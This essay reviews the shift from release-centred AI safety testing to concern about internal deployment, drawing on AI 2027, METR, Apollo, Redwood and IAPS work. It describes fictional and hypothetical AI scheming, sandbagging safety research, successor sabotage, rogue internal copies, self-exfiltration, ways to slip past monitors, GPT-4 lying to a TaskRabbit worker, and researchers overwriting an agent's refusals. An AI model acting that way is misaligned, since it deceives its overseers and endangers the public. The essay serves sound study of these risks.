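*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues (2025), gave dates and numbers to almost everything the earlier scenarios had left vague. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and Lifland is a forecaster. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind.

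OpenBrain aims to build AI that speeds up AI research, so it uses each new model on its own work first and becomes less willing to sell the models as they improve.

| Model | Begins work inside | Copies | Public release | Who checks its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | No figure | Early 2026 | Staff |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Thousands | None in the story | Staff |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 200,000, later 250,000 or more | Only a smaller version, July 2027 | Staff, with help from Agent-2 |
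| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 300,000 | None in the story | Mainly Agent-3 |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | 400,000 | Mid-2028 | Agents 2, 3 and 4 |

The change comes with Agent-2, which OpenBrain uses internally but does not release. Its safety team finds that the model might be able to break into servers, copy itself and survive if it escaped. The company publicly gives this danger as its reason for holding Agent-2 back, but it also wants the model for its own research. The only people who know what Agent-2 can do are its immediate team, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, a few dozen officials, and Chinese spies inside the company. In February 2027, China steals the weights.

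This scenario has far fewer copies than Karnofsky's. In March, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do as much work as 50,000 of the world's best programmers sped up 30 times. But algorithms improve only four times faster than with people alone, because the company runs short of chips for experiments and extra programming helps less and less. By June progress is ten times faster, and in September Agent-4 raises that to 50. This suggests a partial answer to the reader on the Forum, which is that OpenBrain can waste most of its new labour and still speed up its research greatly.

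Because Agent-3 will stay in-house, the safety staff spend less effort on preventing misuse by customers and more on finding out whether it has goals of its own. They can't tell, because Agent-3 appears dishonest less often as training goes on, which could mean that it is more honest or that it lies better. People need several days to check what it does in one day, so they have Agent-2 help.

Outsiders see very little of this. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it takes "deployment" to mean only external deployment, so the institute learns nothing about Agent-3. Independent evaluators get a week with Agent-3-mini before it goes on sale in July, and they find it alarmingly good at helping amateurs design a biological weapon. By then, the full model has been doing the company's research for four months.

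### The memo about Agent-4

In the story, OpenBrain's staff begin to suspect in September 2027 that Agent-4 is working against them. Agent-4 has learned to succeed at research, and it treats the company's rules about honesty as an annoyance. The story presents it as a scheming system that does most of its assigned work well but holds back on the safety research most likely to expose it. It also plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain.

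In "AI 2027", Agent-4 has no reason to break out of the data centre because it can achieve all its goals from inside. It also runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity. To catch it, the staff have to notice that useful research is slightly worse than it should be.

The evidence against Agent-4 is indirect. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety tasks, which suggests they had been using their intelligence to do the work badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also repeatedly detect thoughts about deception and takeover, though these probes are known to give false alarms. The safety team writes a memo, and in October somebody leaks it to the *New York Times*. A joint committee of company and government representatives then has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4.

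*AI 2027* splits into two endings at this point, depending on a decision about internal use. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 finishes Agent-5, which the company deploys internally in November. Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 are supposed to monitor it, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are now far too weak and Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side.

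In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory its copies had used to exchange thoughts. The copies must now communicate in English, which weaker models can read. Several dozen outside researchers join the safety team, and they begin to uncover Agent-4's earlier lies.

Agent-5 makes itself useful to the committee rather than seizing power in November, and by December senior politicians and military leaders are asking it for advice. It could probably attempt a coup, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it waits. The race ending describes that December as probably the last month in which people had a realistic chance of controlling their future. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public about six months later, after showing that it will always refuse malicious requests from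 users. A footnote in *AI 2027* confirms that this is true. The release check works as intended, but it tests for misuse by users, while the danger comes from Agent-5's own aims.

In this story, people therefore don't lose control through public release, but Agent-5 does need to spread beyond OpenBrain to complete its takeover. Politicians give it influence, the army gives it weapons, and it gets factories in special economic zones that produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In 2030, when robots and factories cover much of the planet, a joint successor to Agent-5 and its Chinese rival kills nearly everyone. Agent-5 would have had a much harder time if the officials had kept it on OpenBrain's servers and refused to act on its advice.

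AI 2027 calls its scenario one of many possible futures and says that its uncertainty rises sharply after 2026. It says the progress described for 2027 could easily happen five times faster or slower. The scenario also depends on a technical guess, that in 2027 the models stop reasoning in readable English and begin passing each other long strings of numbers. If that doesn't happen, the paper says, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the outlook considerably better. Each added detail also makes the exact sequence less likely, even if it makes the story more convincing.

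OpenBrain can keep Agent-2 to itself because it is ahead, has the money to buy chips and gains more from faster research than from sales. A company with less money, or with a rival a few weeks behind, might have to sell its best model as soon as it worked.

### What has happened to the forecast?

The dates in *AI 2027* were never quite as firm as the title suggests. In April 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to reach the level they describe, but their median forecasts were somewhat later, and they have since revised them several times.

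In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first part of the story with what had happened. In February, they found that progress across the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the forecast speed. They later added a preliminary figure of about 75%, based on data up to July 2026. Models had improved more slowly than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The forecast for mid-2025 was 85%, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue had slightly beaten the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

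Those grades provide little evidence about whether danger begins inside the developer, because they cover 2025 and OpenBrain doesn't start holding back its best model until January 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought most of their descriptive predictions for 2025 were also on schedule, but those were about things like unreliable assistants and busy coding agents.

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because coding agents had improved faster than he expected. The August edition, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), made only a small further change in the same direction.

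The large change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. On that measure, the real world would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

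They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. By this they mean, roughly, an AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

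Progress can be at 75% of the predicted speed and also five months ahead because the two figures measure different things. The 75% figure combines benchmarks, revenue, computing power and several other measures, while the five-month lead is about how much AI speeds up research at a single company. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that this speed-up was behind their forecast, so the later judgement depends a good deal on METR's new estimate, which has a wide range.

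Lifland and colleagues tried several other methods. Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. They published quickly, warned that the modelling might contain mistakes, and couldn't confidently explain why the earlier version had been so far off.

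In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should move earlier but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He wondered why anyone had needed a METR report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal progress.

Mowshowitz also reported the reaction of Paul Christiano, who now thought AIs might take over within six to twelve months and wanted companies to pause. Christiano's 2019 essay had mostly described a much slower failure.

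## Why did safety testing first centre on public release?

In 2022, Cotra and Karnofsky described AIs taking over from inside the company using them. But when companies and governments began testing models for dangerous abilities in 2023, they mostly wanted to know whether the public could safely use the models. Some of the people involved were well aware of the danger inside the lab. Christiano worked on the tests, and he and Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, helped write a 2023 paper on what such tests should cover, but it mentioned internal deployment only briefly.

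### The replication test of GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it asked more than 50 outside experts to look for flaws in early versions, an exercise known as red-teaming. One group came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano worked and whose evaluation team later became METR. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, ARC's task was to assess one form of power-seeking, the model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

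A language model only produces text, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that ran the commands it wrote and showed it the results. GPT-4 could also reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, running on a rented server with a small amount of money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust. The tasks included tricking a particular person into giving up a password, hiding its traces on the server, and installing an open-source language model on a new machine. The last task was presumably a stand-in for GPT-4 installing its own weights, but none of the tasks OpenAI listed required GPT-4 to steal those weights.

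In the best-known example, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The exchange is evidence that GPT-4 could lie to complete a task. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 had goals of its own, because ARC had given it the task. OpenAI also warned that it had cherry-picked its published examples.

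ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 probably couldn't replicate yet. But ARC couldn't fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the task, and it never had the version that customers received, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI acknowledged that reliably judging the released model would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for either.

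The tests also probably came too late to inform any decision about internal use. Stix and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, which would mean that staff had it from about September 2022. ARC did its work sometime between August 2022 and March 2023. If ARC had found that GPT-4 could replicate itself, OpenAI could still have cancelled the launch, but its own engineers might already have been using the model for months.

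Kinniment, Sato and colleagues later reported a fuller set of tests in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). They built four agents, three from versions of GPT-4 (one of them pre-release) and one from Anthropic's Claude, and gave each agent 12 tasks. The researchers chose tasks that they thought were easier than replicating in the real world, so an agent that failed most of them would be very unlikely to be able to replicate.

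The agents completed only the easiest tasks. One took more than a hundred actions trying to phish a Harvard student who had agreed to be the target, but it researched a different person with the same name. It also refused to continue ten times. The researchers replaced each refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" so it would continue, because they were testing its abilities rather than its inclinations.

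Kinniment and colleagues judged these agents to be far from able to replicate. They were less confident about the next generation, which might be trained with 100 times as much effective computing power. They thought their replication tests would give little assurance about such models without further tests partway through training, so they didn't think one check before release would be enough.

### Why test for replication?

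If every copy of a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can in principle count the copies and switch them off. This stops being true if the model can rent and pay for its own computers. Kinniment and colleagues pointed out that people would then have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over several years. The copies could buy more computing power, train better successors, or make money from ransomware and blackmail, and even fairly crude crimes could do serious harm on that scale.

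Replication is also a convenient warning sign because researchers can break it into smaller tasks and score each one. An AI's goals are much harder to test because an AI with harmful goals could behave well until it is powerful enough to act on them, a possibility known as the treacherous turn. However, a scheming model could also hide its abilities.

Researchers disagreed about whether escape belonged in the test. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, used "self-proliferation" for a group of abilities that included breaking out of the local environment, earning money, renting computers and finding ways to exfiltrate the model's own code and weights. Later researchers called taking the weights self-exfiltration. A model met Kinniment and colleagues' threshold if it could make money, obtain computing power, install and improve itself on new machines,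 and change its approach when something failed. They didn't require it to escape, because somebody else might leak or steal the weights, and the question would then be whether the model could survive outside.

Both definitions kept the older idea that the worst danger begins when a model escapes. The emphasis had moved from a box with one gatekeeper to how a model would pay for servers, but people still worried about copies running where the developer couldn't reach them. That worry is sensible, but it leaves out a model that can't survive for a day on the open internet yet has permission to edit the code that will train its successor.

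If developers use a replication test only to decide whether to release a model, a bad result can leave the model inside the company, where it has the most access, as happens with Agent-2 in *AI 2027*.

### When did the duties begin?

Three documents published between May and July 2023 set out what developers should do about dangerous models. Two were research papers that recommended starting this work during training or earlier. The third, a set of commitments companies made to the US government, was mostly about release.

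Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to begin safety testing before they trained a new model. A developer would test smaller or older models for early signs of danger, use the results to forecast what a larger one might do, and then test the new model at regular intervals during training. Worrying results could be a reason to delay or pause training. Before deployment, the developer would assess the risk again and decide whether the model was safe to deploy and, if so, which safeguards it needed.

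By "deployment" they meant making a model available for use, such as in a product or through an interface for outside software developers. They described it as a large increase in the model's exposure to the outside world. But they added that even internal deployments could require testing beforehand, though they did not say that developers must do it. They were particularly concerned about AI researchers and engineers using the model as a coding assistant, because it might be able to insert subtle weaknesses into their code. This is close to the threat that later became central, and their list of dangerous abilities already included several parts of it, including building new AI systems and knowing who has administrative access to the model's servers.

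Most of the proposals in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concerned deployment. The paper advised developers not to deploy a model if it posed severe risks they couldn't reduce, and to protect its weights and consider deleting them. It suggested that governments might require a licence for wide deployment, much as they require drug companies to test a medicine before selling it. The paper also called for tests for dangerous abilities during training and immediately afterwards, for example by examining a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training.

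Anderljung and colleagues then explained why licensing deployment might not be enough. Thieves could take a model before its release, and companies often use models internally or give them to paid testers first, which blurs the line between development and deployment. A company might also never release a model widely, and instead use it to develop intellectual property to sell in another form. They therefore suggested that governments might license development too. Such a licence could require good security and a risk assessment before training. It would cover the period of internal use, although they didn't propose separate rules for what a model could do during that period.

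In July 2023, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, which are set out in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to red-team models for "all major public releases" that were more powerful overall than the best models then available, examining risks that included biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's capacity to copy itself. They also promised to publish reports on the abilities and limits of significant new models when they released them.

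The companies did make one commitment that applied before release, which was to protect unreleased weights from hackers and disloyal staff and to give access only to people who needed it for their jobs. A company that trained a powerful model and never released it would have to guard the weights, but wouldn't have to red-team the model or tell anyone what it could do. In September the White House announced eight more signatories, who also promised to test their systems before release (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

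| Source | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Test earlier models, then the new one at intervals; delay or pause if necessary | Testing "could" be required | Assess risk before, monitor afterwards |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Test during and after training; possibly require a licence | A reason to license development, with no separate rules | Outside scrutiny, safeguards and possibly a licence |
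| White House commitments, July 2023 | No testing; protect the weights once they exist | Protect the weights | Red-team major releases and publish reports |

### Theft before release

The main pre-release danger that all three documents recognised was that somebody would take the weights. Anderljung and colleagues noted that training the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars, while running a finished one was far cheaper. Many more people could therefore misuse a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta had offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within a week people had posted copies on several websites.

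Theft fits easily into a focus on release, because a stolen model reaches outsiders as a launched one would, but without safeguards or a planned date. The White House document calls the danger "unsanctioned release". Protecting the weights keeps the model inside the company but does little to control what the model does there. Shevlane and colleagues went further than the others by including the model itself among the threats that security teams should consider. They recommended limiting its network access, monitoring its code suggestions and requiring two people to approve any change to the systems it runs on.

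### Why choose release?

People already knew how to regulate products. Carmakers crash-test cars and toymakers check for choking hazards before selling them, and the White House likewise wrote that companies must make products safe "before introducing them to the public". Shevlane and colleagues compared model testing to the safety assessment of food, drugs, airliners and cars. The comparison works well when the danger comes from buying or using the product. METR, which had carried out such tests itself, later objected in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a powerful AI could endanger the public without anyone buying it.

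Rules in other industries could have served as models for an earlier checkpoint. Anderljung and colleagues gave two examples from the United States, where experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and most people who keep certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government and accept inspections. In both cases the object is dangerous while people are still studying it. But they acknowledged that approval during development is less common than approval before sale.

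Misuse by customers was also much easier to see in 2023 than an AI working against its developer. OpenAI examined 12 kinds of risk in GPT-4, including privacy, disinformation and help with weapons, and ARC's replication test came under only one of them. An early version of the model gave people more help with planning attacks and finding illegal goods than the launch version, which OpenAI trained to refuse such requests. Release would expose the model to a huge number of strangers, while a company knew its employees and could dismiss them.

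Developers also thought they needed the public to help them discover what a model could do. Anderljung and colleagues quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that some of a model's abilities are discovered only after a million people have used it. On this view, a careful company should release a model gradually and learn from each stage, which makes release part of the testing as well as the event that testing prepares for. Developers could not learn in the same way from a model used by a few hundred engineers, and they were under less pressure to try.

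A release also has a date, so a journalist or regulator can check whether a company had published its test results by then. Internal use may start with two researchers trying an unfinished checkpoint and spread through the company over several weeks, which makes it hard to write a rule that takes effect before it. Two years later, Apollo's definition still left unclear which systems counted.

Evaluators had little power to choose when to test, because they could test only what a company let them use. ARC's experience with GPT-4 was typical. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), noted that the White House commitments didn't guarantee outside experts access to the version a company was about to release. The commitments also didn't specify how test results should affect the release decision, for instance by requiring that senior staff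 see them first. A company preparing a launch can benefit from outside testers, who can find faults before customers do and reassure the public. It gains less from showing them an unfinished model that it may never sell.

Centring safety testing on public release was reasonable given what models could do at the time. An agent that made errors as basic as researching the wrong Harvard student was unlikely to subvert its developer from within, and when a company used GPT-4 to help write code, people still read most of it. It would be a mistake to keep testing centred on public release once models could do much of the company's research.

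### Government testing and current practice

The UK and the US both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and these also focused on testing models before public release. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before the companies released them. This gave governments their own evidence about new models, but the testing was voluntary and the companies still controlled access.

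RepliBench is a more detailed test of replication, with 86 tasks in 20 groups that cover skills such as passing identity checks, obtaining computing power and avoiding detection. The *RepliBench* page on TakeOverBench, a website that tracks such results, lists a score of 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and notes that the figure hasn't been updated for 13 months. The score is therefore little use for judging the models of late 2026. A high score on separate skills also doesn't show that a model could combine them all while people were trying to stop it.

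Outside evaluators still rely heavily on what companies tell them. When METR assessed GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR wrote in its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) that the answers made its staff more confident that their results weren't misleading. In 2026, the UK institute had difficulty verifying the final configuration of GPT-5.5, much as ARC had with GPT-4 three years earlier.

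Testing before release is still common, but it is no longer the only checkpoint, as Anthropic's early check of Claude Mythos Preview and METR's joint risk report show. Both depended on companies being willing to test early or give outsiders access.

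## What arguments turned attention to internal use?

In early 2024, companies and governments still did most of their safety checks shortly before release. Over the next year and a half, researchers at four organisations argued that this would be too late for some of the worst dangers. They pointed out that a company uses its best AI systems before anyone else does, and may give those systems access that no customer would get. The researchers were mostly reasoning about systems that didn't exist yet, and they had little information about how companies used existing ones.

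### Rogue deployments

Buck Shlegeris leads Redwood Research, a group that works on "AI control", meaning safeguards that should hold even if an AI is scheming. In Redwood's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (June 2024), he asked readers to imagine a model powerful enough that it might well cause a catastrophe if its developer took no precautions. In his scenario, the developer applies precautions to every use of the model, including use by its own staff. For example, a weaker model that the developer trusts might read everything the powerful one writes. A rogue deployment is one without these precautions.

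On this view, a catastrophe can happen in two ways. Either the safeguards operate throughout but fail to catch what is going wrong, or a copy of the model starts running without safeguards (a "rogue deployment") and then causes the catastrophe. To show that its model is safe, a developer therefore has to show both that the model can't do terrible harm under the safeguards and that no copy will run without them. People often leave rogue deployments to a company's security staff. Shlegeris thought safety researchers should work on them too, because a scheming AI that writes software inside the company might well start by creating one.

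The familiar kind of rogue deployment is an escape, in which somebody steals the model or the model copies itself to outside computers. But a copy could also run without safeguards in the developer's own data centre, which Shlegeris called "an underrated possibility". Karnofsky had made a similar suggestion in 2022, that AIs might use their developer's servers as a headquarters. Shlegeris wrote that his own ideas weren't very original, but he named the danger and gave a reason to take it seriously.

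His reason was that an AI that isn't vastly cleverer than people would need to do a lot of work to gain enough power for a catastrophe, while starting an unmonitored copy might take very few steps. Each suspicious step gives the safeguards another chance to catch the AI. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of catching any one suspicious step. A plan with 1,000 such steps has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of going unnoticed, while a plan with five goes unnoticed about 95% of the time. These figures assume that the checks are independent, but a monitor that misses a trick once may miss it every time. After the short plan succeeds, the AI can carry out the long one with nobody checking.

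Shlegeris suspected that internal rogue deployments might be a bigger problem than escapes, mostly because he was optimistic about simple ways to stop a model's weights from leaving. For instance, a developer can limit how much data leaves its data centre, but that doesn't affect a copy that stays inside. However, an internal copy is easier to stop once people know about it, because they know where the data centre is and can shut down everything in it.

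People, as well as the AI itself, might run the model without safeguards. An employee might do it for personal gain or out of laziness, and senior managers might do it during a power struggle. Shlegeris thought that precautions against rogue employees and outside attackers might also be mostly enough against scheming AIs, which would be good news, because companies have reasons to take those precautions even if they don't believe AIs will scheme.

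He wrote that whether internal rogue deployments are a problem at all depends on what access the AIs need for their work. If they do research with direct access to the weights, he thought the problem was probably pretty big. He didn't know how much it would cost a company to monitor every internal use closely enough.

Shlegeris knew of no compelling objection to his claim that catastrophes take many steps. The best objection he had heard was that an AI might be able to corrupt its successor's training in only a few steps. That AI wouldn't need a rogue deployment, because the company itself would train and deploy the successor with the usual safeguards and permissions.

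The term has since spread beyond Redwood. METR used it in its 2026 joint risk report, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduced it to a wider audience in a podcast episode, *Landmark new METR report*.

### Three dangers that a release test misses

In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a framework centered on testing models shortly before release was inadequate, and acknowledged that much of its own work had relied on that framework. Such testing makes sense, it argued, if most of the danger comes from malicious customers or from very large numbers of people using a product. But a powerful AI may also endanger people while its developer merely stores it or uses it in-house, and METR described three ways this could happen.

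METR pointed out that the risk of someone stealing a model is harder to reverse than the risk of customers or staff misusing it. A company can respond to misuse by withdrawing the model from customers or stopping internal use. But it can't undo the training, and someone could steal the weights for as long as the company has them.

Employees could also misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. METR added that society probably doesn't want a few people to decide in secret how to use an extremely powerful AI. This objection applies even if those people break no company rules.

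Finally, AI agents working inside the company could pursue goals that nobody gave them. METR suggested that they might sabotage further AI research, take their own weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into supporting them. It thought some of this could happen even during training, before the company had used the model.

Earlier testing would help with some of these dangers more than others. Managers can learn from a test before internal use that a model is good at hacking, and give it fewer permissions. The test may also reveal bad goals, unless the model hides them. It does little to prevent theft, and a high score may even make the model more attractive to thieves. METR therefore also wanted companies to forecast what their next models would be able to do, and to avoid building any that their safeguards couldn't handle. It wanted them to secure the weights before developing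 more powerful models, and to monitor how people and AIs use the models internally. At a minimum, METR wrote, companies should test for dangerous capabilities before a model comes into wide internal use.

METR also wanted companies to tell the public more about models they hadn't released. One example was an image generator without the usual restrictions that could produce a convincing photograph of any scene. People who know such a system exists can be more suspicious of photographs, even if they can't use the system themselves. But METR acknowledged that openness can conflict with security, since keeping quiet about a model gives thieves less reason to look for it.

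The post is short, and METR didn't describe any case in which one of its three dangers led to disaster. Its argument about timing doesn't depend on such a case, because a test can't prevent harm that happens before it. How much this matters depends on what the model can do before it is tested, which METR didn't try to estimate. METR still considered testing before release necessary, and said it was asking for more attention to neglected work.

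### Apollo's two threats

Stix and colleagues published their report for Apollo Research on 17 April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. In their announcement, they said that much attention had gone to how AI systems interact with the public, leaving "a critical blind spot" about systems that companies use themselves. The report was a long primer on definitions, laws, lessons from other industries and possible scenarios, whereas METR had written a short critique of testing.

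Stix and colleagues described three ways in which an internal system may differ from the one that customers get:

- It may have weaker safeguards, because the company expects its staff to use it responsibly.
- It may have privileged access to things that the company would never open to a customer, such as computing power and the weights of other models.
- The company may use it for privileged tasks, above all for research into better AI.

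Weak safeguards, wide access and consequential work each make the others more dangerous. Weak safeguards matter less on a system that can only answer questions, and wide access matters less if the system only tidies up documentation. Companies have ordinary business reasons to combine all three. An engineer who wants an AI to find out why a training run keeps failing will want it to read the logs, change the code and try again, without refusing or asking permission each time.

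Stix and colleagues worried mainly that automating AI research could lead to loss of control. Suppose Larch, the imaginary model from earlier, is misaligned, and its company has it help train a successor. Larch might leave a flaw in the successor or pass on its own aims. Because the successor is more capable, the company gives it a larger share of the research, and it helps train the next model. As progress speeds up, people check a smaller fraction of the work and rely more on AI systems to do the checking. By the time anybody discovers the original flaw, it may be in every system the company would use to fix it. They also warned that a small group of people could use such systems to gather power without outsiders finding out.

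They made five recommendations. Companies should test their internal systems for scheming and have controls in case the tests miss it. Companies should also set rules for which people and AI systems may use an internal system, and for what purposes. Specific people should be responsible for deciding on internal deployment and overseeing it. Companies should share key information with selected outsiders, such as government agencies. Finally, they should work with governments on emergency plans. A company could start doing most of this without waiting for a law.

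Another paper from the same month, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), cited Apollo's report and made a similar case. It warned that automation could make accidents and misalignment harder to identify, and could damage what it called the AI supply chain in ways that would be hard to notice and costly to reverse. If each model helps produce the next, a company that finds a fault in the data Larch wrote two years ago may have to throw away everything it has trained since.

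### Theft, misuse and sabotage

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, approached internal use partly as a national security question. Later in 2025, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney treated unreleased models as valuable assets that spies and other attackers would try to steal, misuse or sabotage. They judged that the industry's security was probably too weak to keep out the most capable attackers, such as foreign intelligence services.

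Acharya and Delaney also expected that future internal models could learn harmful behaviour without any attacker. An AI might run rogue copies of itself on company servers, exfiltrate itself, or corrupt the development of later models, which they called "successor sabotage". Shlegeris had mentioned this case as an exception, but the IAPS report gave it equal standing with the other two. Acharya and Delaney wanted AI companies to learn from the strict security of nuclear and biological research, and the US government to evaluate more internal systems and share intelligence with the companies.

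In August 2025 the same two researchers made their case to a general audience in AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. They argued that a thief who steals only released models will always be behind the company, and needs its newest internal model to catch up. As evidence about security, they cited a 2023 hack of OpenAI's internal messages, in which the hacker learned about the design of its models, and a July 2025 accident in which a US government employee exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. They also cited Google's statement that its security for Gemini 2.5 was in line with the second of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The fifth level is enough to resist the world's best attackers.

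Market pressure won't lead AI companies to invest enough in security, according to AI Frontiers. The strictest security is extremely expensive and slows research, so a careful company may fall behind a careless one. Some of the work, such as fixing bugs in widely used free software, benefits competitors as much as the company that pays for it. Good security also takes time to build, so a company that waits for a scandal before investing may be too late.

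The article acknowledged that holding a model back can be useful. Companies need time to test, and the period before release can serve as an "adaptation buffer". For example, security firms can use the new model to find and fix weaknesses before criminals get a similar tool. Shortening internal use would therefore give defenders less time to prepare, even though it would also limit how long a misaligned model has to do damage inside the company.

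Delaney later put less emphasis on outside thieves. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, April 2026) reasoned that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a public one, and may be harder. It concentrated instead on dishonest employees and on AI systems that misbehave by themselves. Its reasoning makes theft a weak reason for treating internal use as a separate danger, but is compatible with the earlier article, which was mostly about how much an internal model is worth to a thief.

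### Treating the AI as an insider

If an AI does an employee's job, a company can ask the same questions about the AI that it would ask about an employee. Security specialists already used the term "insider risk" for the harm that people can do with access their employer has given them. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, gives the usual definition of an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access. It points out that the definition still works if "person" is replaced with "entity".

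Delaney and colleagues adapted another idea from the investigation of human wrongdoing. They argued that an internal AI needs means, motive and opportunity to do serious harm. A company can assess means by looking at how well the model does at research and software engineering. It can look for a motive by setting up situations that tempt the model to misbehave when nobody seems to be watching. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and on how well the company monitors it. Since all three are necessary, a company that can't rule out a bad motive can still reduce the danger by taking away permissions.

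*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) makes a similar comparison and notes that AI models in research settings have behaved in ways that resemble human insiders. Some have also covertly tried to extend their own permissions, which would let them do more harm in a real company.

The comparison between an AI and an engineer has limits. A company can run the same AI a thousand times in a staged situation and read everything it writes, which it could never do with an engineer. But among a thousand engineers, the company can expect most to be honest and some to report those who aren't. A thousand copies of a misaligned model may all have the same goals, as in Bostrom's description of a superintelligence whose parts never inform on each other.

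### The argument in five steps

Redwood, METR, Apollo and IAPS emphasised different parts of the problem, but most of what they wrote about misaligned AI fits into one argument:

1. The most capable AI systems go to work inside the developer before anyone outside can use them.
2. Their most valuable use there is AI research.
3. To do that research, they need computing power, access to the company's code and a part in building later models.
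4. People outside the company see little of this.
5. A misaligned system could therefore gain decisive means of taking over before its developer releases it.

"Decisive means" could be hidden copies, control over successors, or enough influence over the company's systems that people could no longer stop it.

The opening premise was well supported in 2025. A developer always has a model before its customers do, and several companies were known to have used theirs for months before release. It is less clear whether they had used their best models for demanding work in that time. AI Frontiers gave the example of an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and which the company didn't intend to release for months. This shows a gap between internal and public abilities, but it is not evidence that OpenAI's engineers used the model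 for anything.

In 2025, the claim about AI research was mainly a forecast. AI Frontiers reported that AI wrote over a quarter of Google's new code, and that Google's engineers had an internal assistant trained on the company's own data. It also cited METR's estimate that GPT-5 could finish about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person around two hours. These figures show that AI had become useful to developers, but not that research was worth more to a company than sales, or that AI had automated research, since a system can write a quarter of the code without choosing any of the experiments. The claim now has considerably more support from METR's more recent estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress.

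The claim about access follows partly from the kind of work involved, since nobody can fix a training program without being able to read it. But how much access an AI needs also depends partly on the company's choices. The company could let the AI suggest changes through a narrow interface, have a person approve each experiment, and keep the weights somewhere the AI can't reach. Shlegeris meant this when he made his conclusion depend on the access that AIs need. However, the company would lose some of the AI's work by withholding access. The evidence in 2025 showed that companies were giving AIs more access over time, but not that they would have to give them dangerous amounts.

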